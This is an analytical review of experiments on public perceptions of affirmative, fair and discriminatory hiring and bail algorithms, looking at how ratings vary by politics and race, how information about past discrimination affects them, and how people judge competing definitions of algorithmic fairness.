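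The fairness ratings in the table also suggest that liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the discriminatory algorithm than about the affirmative one, although Lima and colleagues write that participants disagreed mainly about the algorithm that favours marginalised groups. Liberals put the affirmative algorithm 1.2 points below the fair one, and conservatives put it 1.3 points below. The most liberal participants put the discriminatory algorithm about 2.7 points below the fair one, while the most conservative put it only a little more than one point below. The typical liberal in this experiment therefore seems to think that the affirmative algorithm is less fair than equal treatment but much fairer than a preference for the privileged. The typical conservative objects to both preferences about equally.

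Support is more divided. The affirmative algorithm gets less support than the fair one, by 1.3 points at the conservative end and 0.7 points at the liberal end. Some liberals may be willing to support an algorithm they consider somewhat unfair.

### Politics and race in the bail experiment

Lima and colleagues found no significant interaction between politics and algorithm version in the bail experiment, although trust and objectivity came close (p = 0.06 and 0.07). As in hiring, more liberal participants rated the discriminatory algorithm lower. With each step toward the liberal end of the scale, the affirmative algorithm's fairness rating rose by 0.28 points relative to the discriminatory algorithm's, compared with 0.42 in hiring. The difference between 0.28 and 0.42 is smaller than its standard error, so these results don't show that politics matters for hiring algorithms but not for bail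 algorithms. The most liberal participants also preferred equal treatment in bail, where, by the same calculation, they rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.9 points below the fair one for fairness.

The researchers compared participants who identified as White, about two-thirds of the sample, with everyone else. Non-White participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm 0.79 points higher for fairness, 0.94 for trust, 1.06 for objectivity and 0.94 for support. Ratings did not differ significantly by race for any other version.

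The abstract's claim again depends on the gap between the two algorithms within each group, which can be estimated from the tables. Across all participants, the fair algorithm was rated 1.99 points fairer than the affirmative one, and this gap was 0.91 points larger among White participants than among the rest. White participants make up about 67% of the average, so the gap among non-White participants must have been around 1.99 − (0.67 × 0.91), or 1.4 points.

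| Estimated gap, bail | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White: fair minus affirmative | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Non-White: affirmative minus discriminatory | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| White: fair minus affirmative | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| White: affirmative minus discriminatory | -0.2 | -0.1 | -0.2 | 0.0 |

White participants rated the affirmative algorithm about as low as the discriminatory one. Non-White participants rated it roughly midway between the discriminatory and fair algorithms. Only about 50 non-White participants read each version, so the margin of error is around 0.6 points, but the fair algorithm's lead is probably real on every measure.

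These estimates suggest that the affirmative algorithm did worse in bail than in hiring mainly because of White participants' ratings. They rated it about 0.75 points fairer than the discriminatory algorithm in hiring, but no fairer in bail. Among non-White participants, the gap barely changed (1.2 points in hiring and 1.1 in bail). Their fairness rating for the affirmative algorithm in bail was 43% of the way from the discriminatory algorithm's to the fair one's, almost the same as the 42% for all participants in hiring. An explanation based on competition for places, or on personal responsibility for a criminal record, would have to account for why it applies mainly to White people. Perhaps they are more inclined to see a record as a matter of individual choice. However, the sample is small enough that the two groups could differ this much by chance.

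Lima and colleagues suggest that race matters more for bail because US debates about criminal justice often centre on race, while debates about hiring also concern gender and sexual orientation. But the evidence that race doesn't matter in hiring is weak for two of the four measures, fairness and support. Non-White participants rated the affirmative hiring algorithm 0.26 points higher on fairness and 0.49 higher on support, with margins of error of nearly 0.6, so differences as large as those in bail remain possible. The racial differences in trust and objectivity were close to zero in hiring, so the contrast with bail is probably real for those measures. Group identity did matter in the team's separate hiring experiment, *Lay Perceptions*, where information about systemic injustice moved advantaged and disadvantaged groups' views in opposite directions.

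"Non-White" is a crude category because it combines everyone who did not identify as White. Across both experiments, 14% of participants identified as Black, 9% as Asian and 4% as multiracial. When the researchers split the group up, Asian participants' views of the affirmative algorithm were closer to Black participants' views than to White participants' views, but the subgroups were too small for a proper test. Non-White participants may also have been more liberal on average. The researchers analysed race and politics separately, so the tables do not show how much of the racial difference would remain between people with the same politics.

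### Gender

Earlier research has found that women are more likely than men to endorse affirmative action. Lima and colleagues expected something similar but found no significant interaction between gender and version in either experiment. (They compared men with all other participants, because few people identified as non-binary or transgender.)

Their tables show one gender difference that they do not discuss. Men rated the fair hiring algorithm higher than other participants did on all four measures, by 0.57 to 0.79 points. Each difference would be significant if it were the only comparison. But the researchers made four comparisons for every measure, and when the interaction as a whole is not significant, a single significant difference may well be due to chance. The difference was also much smaller for bail, at 0.25 points or less.

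If the difference between women and men is real, it concerns the promise of equal treatment, not the preference for marginalised groups. Women may be less ready to believe that a tool trained on past hiring decisions treats everyone equally.

### Who comes to mind as marginalised?

The descriptions never name the groups that the algorithm favours. Participants who read "historically marginalized groups" are left to decide which groups that means, and they may think of different ones or of none in particular. Lima and colleagues propose this as a source of the disagreement over affirmative algorithms.

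After participants gave their ratings, the researchers asked them which groups came to mind as historically marginalised in their country. The first author sorted the answers into categories.

| Category mentioned | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic groups | 79% | 84% |
| Women (or men) | 31% | 15% |
| Low-income people | 10% | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 15% | 10% |

In the hiring experiment, each step towards the liberal end of the scale multiplied the odds of mentioning a racial group by about 1.6 and the odds of mentioning LGBTQ+ people by about 2.1. By a rough conversion, nearly 90% of the most liberal participants mentioned a racial group, compared with a little over half of the most conservative. Lima and colleagues write that liberals in this experiment also mentioned low-income people more often, but their regression shows no such difference. White participants were less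 likely than others to mention a racial group in the bail experiment but not in the hiring one, and the ratings followed the same racial pattern.

The idea comes from a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt that people of all political views judge right and wrong by asking who is harmed, and disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of these assumptions. The assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behaviour, and helped to explain the link between ideology and moral judgment. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread.

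The theory could explain why people disagree about hiring algorithms. People who think of vulnerability in terms of groups would see Dana as the likely victim of an unfair job market, and the extra points as helping to make up for it. Those who think of vulnerability as individual would say that Dana and Paul start out equally exposed to bad luck and bad treatment, and that the algorithm has treated Paul badly.

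Lima and colleagues' data do not show that beliefs about which groups are marginalised cause people's ratings of the affirmative hiring algorithm. Liberals named more marginalised groups and gave the algorithm more trust and support, but the researchers did not report whether the individual participants who named more groups also rated it higher. Even if those participants did, a third factor could explain both. A liberal might name several groups because the topic comes up often in the news they follow, and support the algorithm because they generally favour intervention in the labour market. Changing which groups that person considers marginalised would then not change their rating.

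The influence could also run the other way, since people who have just endorsed a preference may look for groups that deserve it. The hiring experiment provides some evidence against this, because the version participants read had no detectable effect on the groups they named.

The gender results don't fit well with the proposed explanation that beliefs about who is marginalised drive the ratings. In the hiring experiment, the odds of naming women (or men) as marginalised were about three times as high among participants who weren't men as among men, and the same was true for LGBTQ+ people. If the explanation were right, these participants should have rated the affirmative hiring algorithm higher than men did, but the two groups' ratings were nearly identical. The comparison between the two experiments also counts against the explanation, since participants named racial groups more often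 in bail than in hiring, yet the affirmative algorithm did worse in bail.

The measure may partly explain this result. Asking which groups "come to mind" records what people think of first. A conservative who writes only "Black Americans" may readily agree that women have been marginalised too. The category for women also includes answers that named men, so it mixes opposite beliefs about who has been held back.

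A better test would change people's assumptions and see whether their ratings change too. Womick and colleagues did this for other moral questions and found that people's evaluations shifted. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, told Manne (2026) that messages or media coverage highlighting someone's vulnerability could "meaningfully shift" how people judge an issue. Nobody seems to have tried this with hiring algorithms and a named group. Lima and colleagues' paragraphs on past discrimination didn't change the ratings, but those paragraphs named no group.

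### What people think of affirmative action without algorithms

There is much more research on affirmative action by employers. *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 35 years of this research, with at least 126 separate samples and 29,000 people. It related attitudes to the features of each programme, the characteristics of the people judging it and how the researchers presented it, including whether they justified it. The results broadly fitted theories of self-interest, of fairness in organisations and of racism. Any of these could explain a low rating of the affirmative algorithm. The hiring vignette also gives participants no justification for the algorithm, which might raise its rating.

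Studies in this area tend to find that people like a programme less as it gives more weight to group membership and less to merit. *Meritocracy and Opposition to Affirmative Action* (Son Hing, Bobocel and Zanna, 2002) suggests that people may care about merit, or they may dislike programmes that do a lot for groups they are prejudiced against and use merit as an excuse. An earlier study by Bobocel and colleagues measured both belief in merit and prejudice. When a programme allowed a less qualified candidate to win, belief in merit predicted opposition and prejudice did not. When the programme respected merit, more prejudiced people opposed it more. Both explanations therefore seem to be right, but for different programmes.

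The affirmative hiring algorithm falls somewhere between these cases, since it takes group membership into account but need not pass over a better candidate.

Son Hing and colleagues then asked whether people who believe in merit would accept a preference if they thought employers discriminate. They measured the beliefs of 108 Canadian students and, a month later, asked them to judge a programme that a company was supposedly considering. Under the programme, the company would hire a woman, a member of a visible minority or a physically disabled person who met a minimum standard ahead of a possibly better-qualified applicant from outside these groups. A stronger belief in merit went with stronger opposition among students who perceived little discrimination, but made no difference among those who perceived a lot. Perceiving discrimination went with less opposition only among students who believed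 strongly in merit.

These students might also have differed in some other way, such as being more liberal, a problem that Lima and colleagues' data share. Son Hing and colleagues therefore ran a second study that changed perceptions of discrimination through the wording of a questionnaire. Some students rated statements that are easy to agree with (discrimination *sometimes* occurs) and others rated statements that are hard to agree with (it *always* occurs). The researchers expected students who agreed to conclude that they perceive a lot of discrimination. This study also supported the hypothesis, which makes it some of the best available evidence that beliefs about discrimination can affect attitudes to a preference.

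But the effect applies only to people who care strongly about merit, and in the first study it made them less opposed without making them supporters. The average opposition was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Son Hing and colleagues note that, in most earlier studies, people who perceived more discrimination were just as opposed as others to programmes that clearly violate merit. If the same is true of algorithms, researchers could not reliably predict a person's rating from their list of marginalised groups without also knowing how much that person cares about merit.

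How strongly a plan favors underrepresented groups also affects who supports it. Kravitz and Klineberg (2000), in *Reactions to Two Versions of Affirmative Action Among Whites, Blacks, and Hispanics*, asked more than 1,100 people in the Houston area about what they considered a typical affirmative action plan and about a plan that favored an underrepresented group only to break ties between equally qualified candidates. White respondents preferred the tiebreaker plan, while Black and Hispanic respondents preferred the typical one. Kravitz and Klineberg (2004), in *Predicting Affirmative Action Attitudes*, found that race and perceived self-interest mattered more as plans became stronger, while political orientation best predicted attitudes to plans of intermediate strength.

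This fits the hiring experiment quite well. An algorithm that favours marginalised applicants only among the similarly qualified is close to a tiebreaker, and participants' politics was related to how they rated it, while their race was not. An algorithm that openly added points and let a lower-scoring applicant win would probably divide people more by race. It fits the bail experiment less well, because the preference there also applied only among similar defendants, yet race did matter. Participants may have seen release from jail as a much bigger favour than an interview.

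### The argument over a tie

Wijesundara's *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* discusses two common objections to group preferences. One is that they devalue merit and what people deserve. The other is that rights belong to individuals, so a preference for a whole group wrongs people outside it and rewards some members who have no special claim. Someone who holds these views would see Paul as an applicant with a good résumé who has never kept anyone out of a job, and would add that Dana may have had an easier life than he did. On this view, a company that considers their groups is no longer judging them as individuals, and the objection is much the same whether it favours Dana's group or Paul's. The most conservative participants rated the two algorithms more or less in line with this view.

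The merit objection is weaker against the affirmative algorithm than against the Canadian programme, because two applicants who both score 80 are equally deserving as far as anyone can tell. People can still object that equal candidates should have equal chances. Bobocel and colleagues studied this belief separately as the "consistency" principle, that employers should treat everyone the same when hiring.

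Supporters of the preference reply that treating people equally now carries past injustice forward. President Lyndon Johnson gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1965 speech at Howard University, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Affirmative Action*. He said you cannot free a person who "for years, has been hobbled by chains", put them on the starting line and believe that the race is fair. The psychologists Clayton and Tangri, quoted by Son Hing and colleagues, apply this argument to hiring. They write that counting group membership "does not unbalance an equitable state, but rather restores balance", because the system already gives weight to belonging to the majority. Wijesundara adds that discrimination works against groups, so the response has to work for groups too.

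The two sides can agree about merit and still disagree about Dana. One takes her score of 80 at face value. The other thinks that recruiters have undervalued people like her for years, that the algorithm has learned to do the same, and that an unbiased process would have given her 85. An employer could investigate this factual dispute by comparing the job performance of people with the same score. If employees from marginalised groups regularly outperformed others with the same score, even a strict believer in merit would have a reason to correct the scores. If they performed the same, the case for the preference would depend on what society owes to people it has excluded, which cannot be settled with job performance data.

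## Does information about past discrimination change the ratings?

Lima and colleagues found that telling people about past injustice had no detectable effect on their view of affirmative algorithms, in either hiring or bail. They had expected it to improve that view. An affirmative algorithm makes sense as a remedy only if there is something to remedy, and people who think hiring has been fair will probably see it as another kind of discrimination. In *Lay Perceptions*, their separate experiment on an algorithm biased against Black applicants, the information seems to have moved White and non-White participants' ratings in opposite directions.

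### Two paragraphs before the vignette

The hiring experiment had three groups. The first read two paragraphs about past discrimination and its lasting effects, then rated how fair hiring is in their country. The second only gave that rating, and the third did neither. The bail experiment had the same three conditions, with paragraphs about courts.

The researchers thought the rating question alone might improve the affirmative algorithm's ratings by making people think about unfairness. They expected the paragraphs to improve them more, since these could also inform people who believed that hiring was fair.

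Information about past discrimination did not significantly change the ratings for either hiring or bail. In hiring, the p-values for a general effect ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across the four measures. The researchers had predicted that the effect would differ between algorithms, but the p-values for such a difference ranged from 0.48 to 0.67.

In the hiring experiment, the participants who read the paragraphs joined later than the others, which is a particular weakness. Lima and colleagues added this group only after they saw that the rating question alone made no difference and suspected that it was too simple. If these participants happened to be less sympathetic to group preferences, that could have hidden a real effect. The bail experiment avoids this problem because the researchers recruited everyone at the same time.

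The paragraphs also did little to change people's views of hiring itself. The table compares people who read them with people who only answered the rating question, on scales from -3 to 3.

| Drop in perceived fairness after reading | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Distributive | 0.02* | 0.51 |
| Interpersonal | 0.15* | 0.56 |
| In general | 0.22* | 0.56 |

*Not significant.*

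This makes the hiring experiment a weak test. If the paragraphs barely changed what people believed about hiring, they had little chance of changing ratings through those beliefs. The bail experiment is a better test because readers did change their beliefs, judging bail decisions to be about half a point less fair. They still rated the algorithms much as everyone else did.

Lima and colleagues suggest that the paragraphs failed because identity and political beliefs are hard to change. That doesn't fit the bail experiment very well, since beliefs about bail did change. A simpler possibility is that the effect was too small to detect. With about 50 people per group, a comparison between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Even if every one-point drop in the perceived fairness of bail raised the affirmative algorithm's rating by half a point, which would be quite a strong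 link, the paragraphs would have raised the rating by less than 0.3 points. An effect that small would usually go undetected in this experiment.

The wording may also have made an effect less likely. Everyone who rated the affirmative algorithm read that it favoured groups "historically discriminated against", so even people who didn't read the paragraphs were briefly told about past discrimination. The paragraphs also didn't connect this history to the algorithm, so participants had to work out for themselves that the preference might offset the injustice.

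### An algorithm that marks down Black applicants

In *Lay Perceptions*, Lima and colleagues named the groups. All 716 participants, again US residents on Prolific, read about a company that uses an algorithm to score job applicants. In the scenario, an investigation later finds that the algorithm gives Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. No participants read about a fair or affirmative algorithm.

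Half the participants first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring. These were almost identical to the paragraphs in the other experiment, except that they named Black and White applicants. The researchers also varied how much they explained about the algorithm. A third of participants got no explanation, a third read that it learns from the company's past screening decisions, and a third read both this and that it will repeat any bias in those decisions.

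Participants rated the algorithm on scales from -3 to 3. The averages were -1.41 for distributive fairness, -1.28 for procedural fairness, -1.33 for interpersonal fairness and -1.40 for trust. Neither the paragraphs nor the explanations had a significant overall effect on any of these ratings.

The researchers had also planned to compare racial groups, so they recruited roughly equal numbers of White participants (372) and others (344). The averages below come from their regression.

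| Average rating | Distributive fairness | Procedural fairness | Interpersonal fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White, no paragraphs | -1.56 | -1.46 | -1.35 | -1.48 |
| Non-White, paragraphs | -1.17 | -1.08 | -1.04 | -1.29 |
| Change | +0.39 | +0.38 | +0.31 | +0.19* |
| White, no paragraphs | -1.32 | -1.11 | -1.34 | -1.27 |
| White, paragraphs | -1.59 | -1.46 | -1.57 | -1.55 |
| Change | -0.27* | -0.35 | -0.23* | -0.28* |

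*Change not significant.*

Reading about past discrimination led non-White participants to rate the algorithm as somewhat less unfair and White participants to rate it as somewhat more unfair. These changes cancelled out, so the overall effect was close to zero. All the averages stayed well below zero, on the unfair side of the scale.

### How solid is the split between racial groups?

There is fairly good evidence that the two groups responded differently. The difference between their changes in ratings is significant on all four measures, and is 0.66 points for distributive fairness and 0.73 points for procedural fairness.

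It is much less clear how far each group moved. Lima and colleagues write that non-White participants reported higher trust, but the rise of 0.19 points is not much larger than its standard error of 0.16. They repeated the analysis with ordinal regressions, which don't assume the steps on a rating scale are equally far apart. They describe the results as consistent, and the racial difference remains significant for the three kinds of fairness. But it is no longer significant for trust, and none of the rises among non-White participants is significant. Among White participants, only the drop in procedural fairness is significant in the original analysis.

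White participants who read the paragraphs also described themselves as about 0.3 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than White participants who did not. A follow-up survey a month later suggested that this imbalance was an accident of random assignment, not an effect of the text. The researchers doubt that it affected their findings. But in the team's other hiring experiment, each step towards the liberal end lowered the discriminatory algorithm's fairness rating by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the imbalance might explain 0.06 to 0.09 of the 0.27-point drop in distributive fairness.

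Without the paragraphs, White participants rated the algorithm's procedural fairness 0.35 points higher than non-White participants did. With the paragraphs, White participants rated it 0.38 points lower. The groups disagreed by about as much in both cases, but in opposite directions. Lima and colleagues conclude that the paragraphs created a disagreement between groups that otherwise largely agreed, which is misleading for procedural fairness.

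The most surprising claim is that people became more positive about an algorithm that discriminated against their own group. This can only apply to the 127 Black participants, since the algorithm did not mark down anyone else. Their distributive fairness rating rose by about 0.31 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The 123 Asian participants' rating rose by almost the same amount, so the rise does not seem specific to the group the algorithm harmed.

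### Did biased recruiters make the algorithm look better?

Lima and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the paragraphs drawing attention to human prejudice. Non-White readers who have just been thinking about recruiters turning away Black applicants may find even a biased algorithm relatively acceptable.

Other research makes this plausible. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021) reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Emphasising unequal medical outcomes made participants more inclined to have algorithms decide which patients get priority. In *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, Wu (2025) found that people who attributed inequality to external factors were more likely to prefer algorithmic decisions. The paper covers seven experiments with 961 people,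 and one of the experiments was about recruitment. But both papers are about preferring algorithms as decision-makers, and someone can prefer an algorithm to a prejudiced recruiter without thinking that a biased algorithm is fair.

*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an experiment on redistributing income in which more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Concern about biased decisions did not explain their preference.

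The team's data only weakly support the explanation. If the algorithm looked better beside biased humans, non-White participants should have found it more objective and trusted it more after reading the paragraphs. Their ratings of its objectivity rose by only 0.17 points, and neither this rise nor the rise in trust is significant. The researchers also asked whether humans or algorithms are more biased, and how far this algorithm could reduce human bias. They report how the answers varied with the explanations of how the algorithm works, but not with the paragraphs. That comparison would be the most direct test, and anyone could run it because the data are public.

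The ratings might also have risen because participants were comparing mild treatment with harsh treatment, rather than a machine with humans. Participants read that companies had refused to hire Black applicants at all, and then that an algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores. After an outright refusal, a lower score may seem mild, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A new experiment could test this by describing past discrimination by other algorithms. The algorithm's ratings should still rise if people are comparing how harsh the treatment is, but not if they are comparing the machine with humans.

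Neither comparison explains why White participants became more critical. Lima and colleagues suggest that the paragraphs taught these participants about racial injustice or reminded them of it. They are unlikely to have learned about it from the paragraphs, because they already agreed that hiring is racially unjust (1.69 on a scale from -3 to 3), and the paragraphs did not significantly change this view. A reminder seems more plausible, because White participants may not have had discrimination in mind when they read about the algorithm. Non-White participants are more likely to have experienced discrimination, so they would not have needed a reminder.

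White participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced. The researchers doubt that participants simply gave the answers they thought were expected, because that should have changed everyone's ratings in the same way. But White participants probably felt more pressure than others from paragraphs describing the advantages of White people.

### Explaining how the algorithm learns

Participants who read that the algorithm learns from past decisions agreed more strongly that algorithms repeat human bias, by 0.60 points. The difference was 0.76 points for those who also read the explicit warning. The warning also made people less confident that the algorithm could reduce human bias. But neither explanation changed the overall ratings of fairness or trust.

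One possible reason is that every participant already knew that the algorithm scored Black applicants lower, and explaining how it came to do so doesn't make the scores any less fair. Among White participants, however, the explicit warning lowered trust by about 0.6 points and ratings of distributive fairness by about 0.4.

Among participants who hadn't read about past discrimination, either explanation also reduced blame for the developers by 0.55 to 0.70 points on a seven-point scale and increased blame for the company by about 0.5 points. This makes sense because the algorithm had learned from the company's own decisions.

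It may also help reconcile these results with those of Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti, who found that explanations do matter. In their experiments, members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively when an algorithm discriminated against them because of unrepresentative training data, or because it used a stand-in for group membership such as a ZIP code. They did not when the cause was statistical classification based on facts about the group. Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti argue that people see the first two causes as the kind of social sorting that humans do. Their participants judged the company that used the algorithm, and Lima and colleagues' explanations also made people blame the company more.

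Information about bias might also affect how people use an algorithm. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI system's help, and with both that help and a visual explanation of the system's bias. According to the title, the explanations made the decisions fairer, a kind of benefit that ratings alone would not show.

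### Should the company change the algorithm or stop using it?

Participants in *Lay Perceptions* also rated, from -3 to 3, their agreement that the algorithm "should not be determining scores" and that its process should change. Lima and colleagues call agreement with the first statement support for a ban, although the statement doesn't mention a law. Average agreement was 1.34 with the first statement and 1.95 with the second.

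The paragraphs on discrimination split the racial groups here too. After reading them, non-White participants' agreement with a ban fell by 0.35 points, while White participants' agreement rose by about 0.31. White participants' agreement that the algorithm should change also rose, by 0.28 points. The researchers report increases of 0.66 and 0.43 among White participants, but these figures are the differences between the two groups' changes. The split disappeared when the researchers accounted for fairness and trust ratings, so it probably reflects the same change of view as those ratings.

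When the researchers considered all the ratings together, only trust predicted support for a ban. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.42 points less agreement with a ban. Support for changing the algorithm was related to distributive and procedural fairness as well as trust. People may want to repair an algorithm they consider unfair and ban one they distrust, but the ratings are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

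The researchers report that the explanations had no significant effect on these opinions, but one result in their tables contradicts this. Among people who hadn't read about past discrimination, the explicit warning that the algorithm repeats human bias raised support for a ban by 0.49 points (p ≈ 0.02). Across all participants, I roughly calculate a rise of about 0.36 points. With this many comparisons, one such result could be luck. But a real effect would also make sense, since some people may have accepted a flawed algorithm in the hope that it would at least improve on human recruiters.

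### Do the two experiments contradict each other?

One experiment found no effect of information about past discrimination, and the other found effects that depended on race. These results are compatible. About two-thirds of participants in the first hiring experiment were White. If the information had changed the discriminatory algorithm's fairness rating by -0.27 points among White participants and +0.39 among the rest, as in *Lay Perceptions*, the average change would have been about -0.05, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

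Lima and colleagues did not report whether the paragraphs affected racial groups differently in the first experiment, which had too few participants to tell. Only about 17 non-White people rated the discriminatory hiring algorithm after reading the paragraphs.

Naming the groups may also matter. The researchers left them unnamed in the first experiment, partly because they reasonably worried that people might dismiss information that portrays them as privileged. But White participants in *Lay Perceptions* read that White applicants have unfair advantages and, if anything, became more critical of the algorithm. Leaving the groups unnamed may have made the paragraphs less vivid without preventing much defensiveness.

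Neither experiment shows how information about past discrimination affects White and non-White people's views of an *affirmative* algorithm. If the information reminds White people of injustice, they should rate this algorithm higher. If it makes any algorithm look better than a biased recruiter, non-White people should also rate the affirmative algorithm higher, along with the fair and control algorithms.

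### Stories and reasons

Lima and colleagues suggest telling people about injustice through someone's personal experience of discrimination instead of two impersonal paragraphs, since earlier research found that personal experiences can help to bridge political divides. A participant might read about an applicant like Dana who sent out 50 applications, heard nothing, and later learned that a less qualified colleague had got an interview. This might work better than the impersonal text, but it could also prompt sympathy for an applicant like Paul who had been equally unlucky.

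Research on economic inequality suggests that persuading Americans of an injustice may not be enough to win their support for a remedy. In *'The Economy Is Rigged'*, Culpepper, Shandler and colleagues (2025) found that stories blaming inequality on an unfair system can increase support for redistribution, but the United States was an exception among the six countries studied. They link this to distrust in the government's ability to act. Similarly, a person might accept that hiring has been unjust and still doubt that software trained on past decisions can put it right.

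Lima and colleagues also propose presenting affirmative algorithms in terms of justice instead of group preference. A simple test would be to show only some participants an extra sentence in the affirmative version, stating that the developers introduced the preference to offset bias in the recruiters' past decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 points, the researchers would need about 450 people for each version, three times as many as rated the affirmative hiring algorithm in the original experiment.

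## Which kinds of fairness do people want in a hiring algorithm?

The fair algorithm in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment gives similarly qualified applicants equal chances, which is one of many things "fair" can mean. When researchers describe several kinds of fairness to jobseekers, they most favor an algorithm that ignores race and gender. But many people give up that preference after reading that ignoring race or gender can hurt the groups it is supposed to protect.

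### Three rules and one pool of applicants

To state the rules exactly, let R = 1 mean the algorithm recommends an applicant for interview, Q = 1 mean the applicant is qualified, and G be the applicant's group, either m (marginalised) or p (privileged). P(R = 1 | G = m) is the share of marginalised applicants the algorithm recommends.

- *Fairness through unawareness* means that the algorithm never receives G. It works out the score from the applicant's other information, X, so score = f(X), and two people with the same X get the same score.
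- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates: P(R = 1 | G = m) = P(R = 1 | G = p).
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the qualified: P(R = 1 | Q = 1, G = m) = P(R = 1 | Q = 1, G = p).

Unawareness restricts the algorithm's inputs, while demographic parity and equal opportunity restrict its outputs. An employer has to know applicants' groups to check either output restriction.

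Suppose 100 people from Paul's group and 100 from Dana's apply to a company that has 50 interviews to offer. Paul's group has 60 qualified applicants and Dana's has 40. The company has long recruited at certain colleges, and its algorithm, which has no data on anyone's group, has learned to favour their graduates. Among the qualified applicants, 40 from Paul's group and 10 from Dana's went to one of these colleges, and the algorithm recommends those 50. The table compares this result with the splits that the other two rules require.

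| Rule | Interviews (Paul's group / Dana's) | Selection rate | Selection rate among the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 40 / 10 | 40% / 10% | 67% / 25% |
| Demographic parity | 25 / 25 | 25% / 25% | 42% / 63% |
| Equal opportunity | 30 / 20 | 30% / 20% | 50% / 50% |

All three rules give interviews only to qualified people, so they differ only in who benefits. Demographic parity gives a qualified person in Dana's group a better chance of an interview than a qualified person in Paul's. Equal opportunity removes that difference but gives Dana's group fewer interviews, because fewer of its members are qualified. All three rules could give the same result if the groups had the same share of qualified people and nothing on a résumé favoured either group.

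A common test for unequal results is the 80% rule, which *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) applies to a loan algorithm. An algorithm fails if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other group's. The unaware algorithm fails with a ratio of 25%, and the equal-opportunity split fails with a ratio of 67%, although the split treats qualified people in both groups alike.

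Equal opportunity also has a practical problem, because someone has to decide who is qualified and a hiring algorithm usually has only recruiters' past decisions to go by. If recruiters would have recognised only 20 of the 40 qualified people in Dana's group, an algorithm that satisfied equal opportunity according to their records would give Paul's group three interviews for every one it gave Dana's.

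### How an algorithm can sort people by group without knowing it

The unaware algorithm favours Paul's group because college is a *proxy* for group membership, meaning that an applicant's college gives some information about their group. In this example, the company can easily fix this by dropping college from the data. If the algorithm then picks at random among the 100 qualified applicants, about 30 interviews go to Paul's group and 20 to Dana's.

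Real data contain many weaker proxies, and removing the obvious ones may achieve little. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tests this on Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list. Facebook agreed to remove certain demographic features from the algorithm and called the new version Special Ad Audiences. When the researchers gave both tools lists skewed by gender, age, race or politics, both produced audiences with the same kinds of skew. An employer who used Special Ad Audiences to advertise a job to people resembling its mostly male staff would therefore probably still reach mostly men.

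A proxy can also carry real information about ability. Experience in a male-dominated industry, for example, helps predict both an applicant's gender and whether they can do the job, so deleting it leaves the algorithm with slightly less information about both.

### What jobseekers thought of the three rules

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart tested all three rules in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*. They recruited 575 full-time US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed responses from 557. Participants imagined finding an advert for a suitable job, with a notice that the company screens applicants by algorithm. Every notice said that the algorithms "uphold inclusive and fair recruiting practices" with respect to race, gender, age and other protected characteristics. The control notice included only this statement, while the other three each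 added a description of one rule.

The unawareness notice said that the algorithms do not consider these characteristics and that they ensure equal treatment "by remaining blind". The demographic-parity notice said that the algorithms continually screen for disparities to ensure equal outcomes, such as similar chances of an interview for Black and white applicants. The equal-opportunity notice was almost the same, but it referred to equal opportunities instead of equal outcomes and limited the example to applicants "who are qualified for the position". Participants then rated the algorithms' fairness on scales from 1 to 5.

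| Notice | Procedural fairness | Distributive fairness | Overall fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.35 | 3.37 | 3.43 |
| Unawareness | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Demographic parity | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.38* |
| Equal opportunity | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.45 |

*The paper prints 3.66, but only a figure of about 3.38 fits its average for the whole sample.*

Unawareness did best on all three measures, though its lead was modest. On procedural fairness, it scored 0.22 points above the control notice, or about 0.3 standard deviations. In earlier theoretical work, Morse and others had predicted that unawareness would do worst on procedural fairness and equal opportunity would do best.

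Morse and colleagues also write that the equal-opportunity notice made the algorithms seem less fair than the control notice did, but its average scores were slightly higher than the control's on all three measures. The discrepancy probably comes from their regression, which adjusts for participants' general views of AI and compares each notice with the average of all four, not with the control.

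The results for demographic parity and equal opportunity are hard to interpret because participants barely noticed those rules. When asked whether the algorithms could ensure equal outcomes, readers of the parity notice averaged 3.68 and the control group 3.45, which is not a significant difference. The difference was similarly small when readers of the equal-opportunity notice were asked about equal opportunities (3.85 against 3.64). Every participant had already read a promise of fair recruiting, so a further promise of equal outcomes or opportunities may have seemed to add little. Blindness was new information, and readers of that notice clearly noticed it (3.93 against 2.74).

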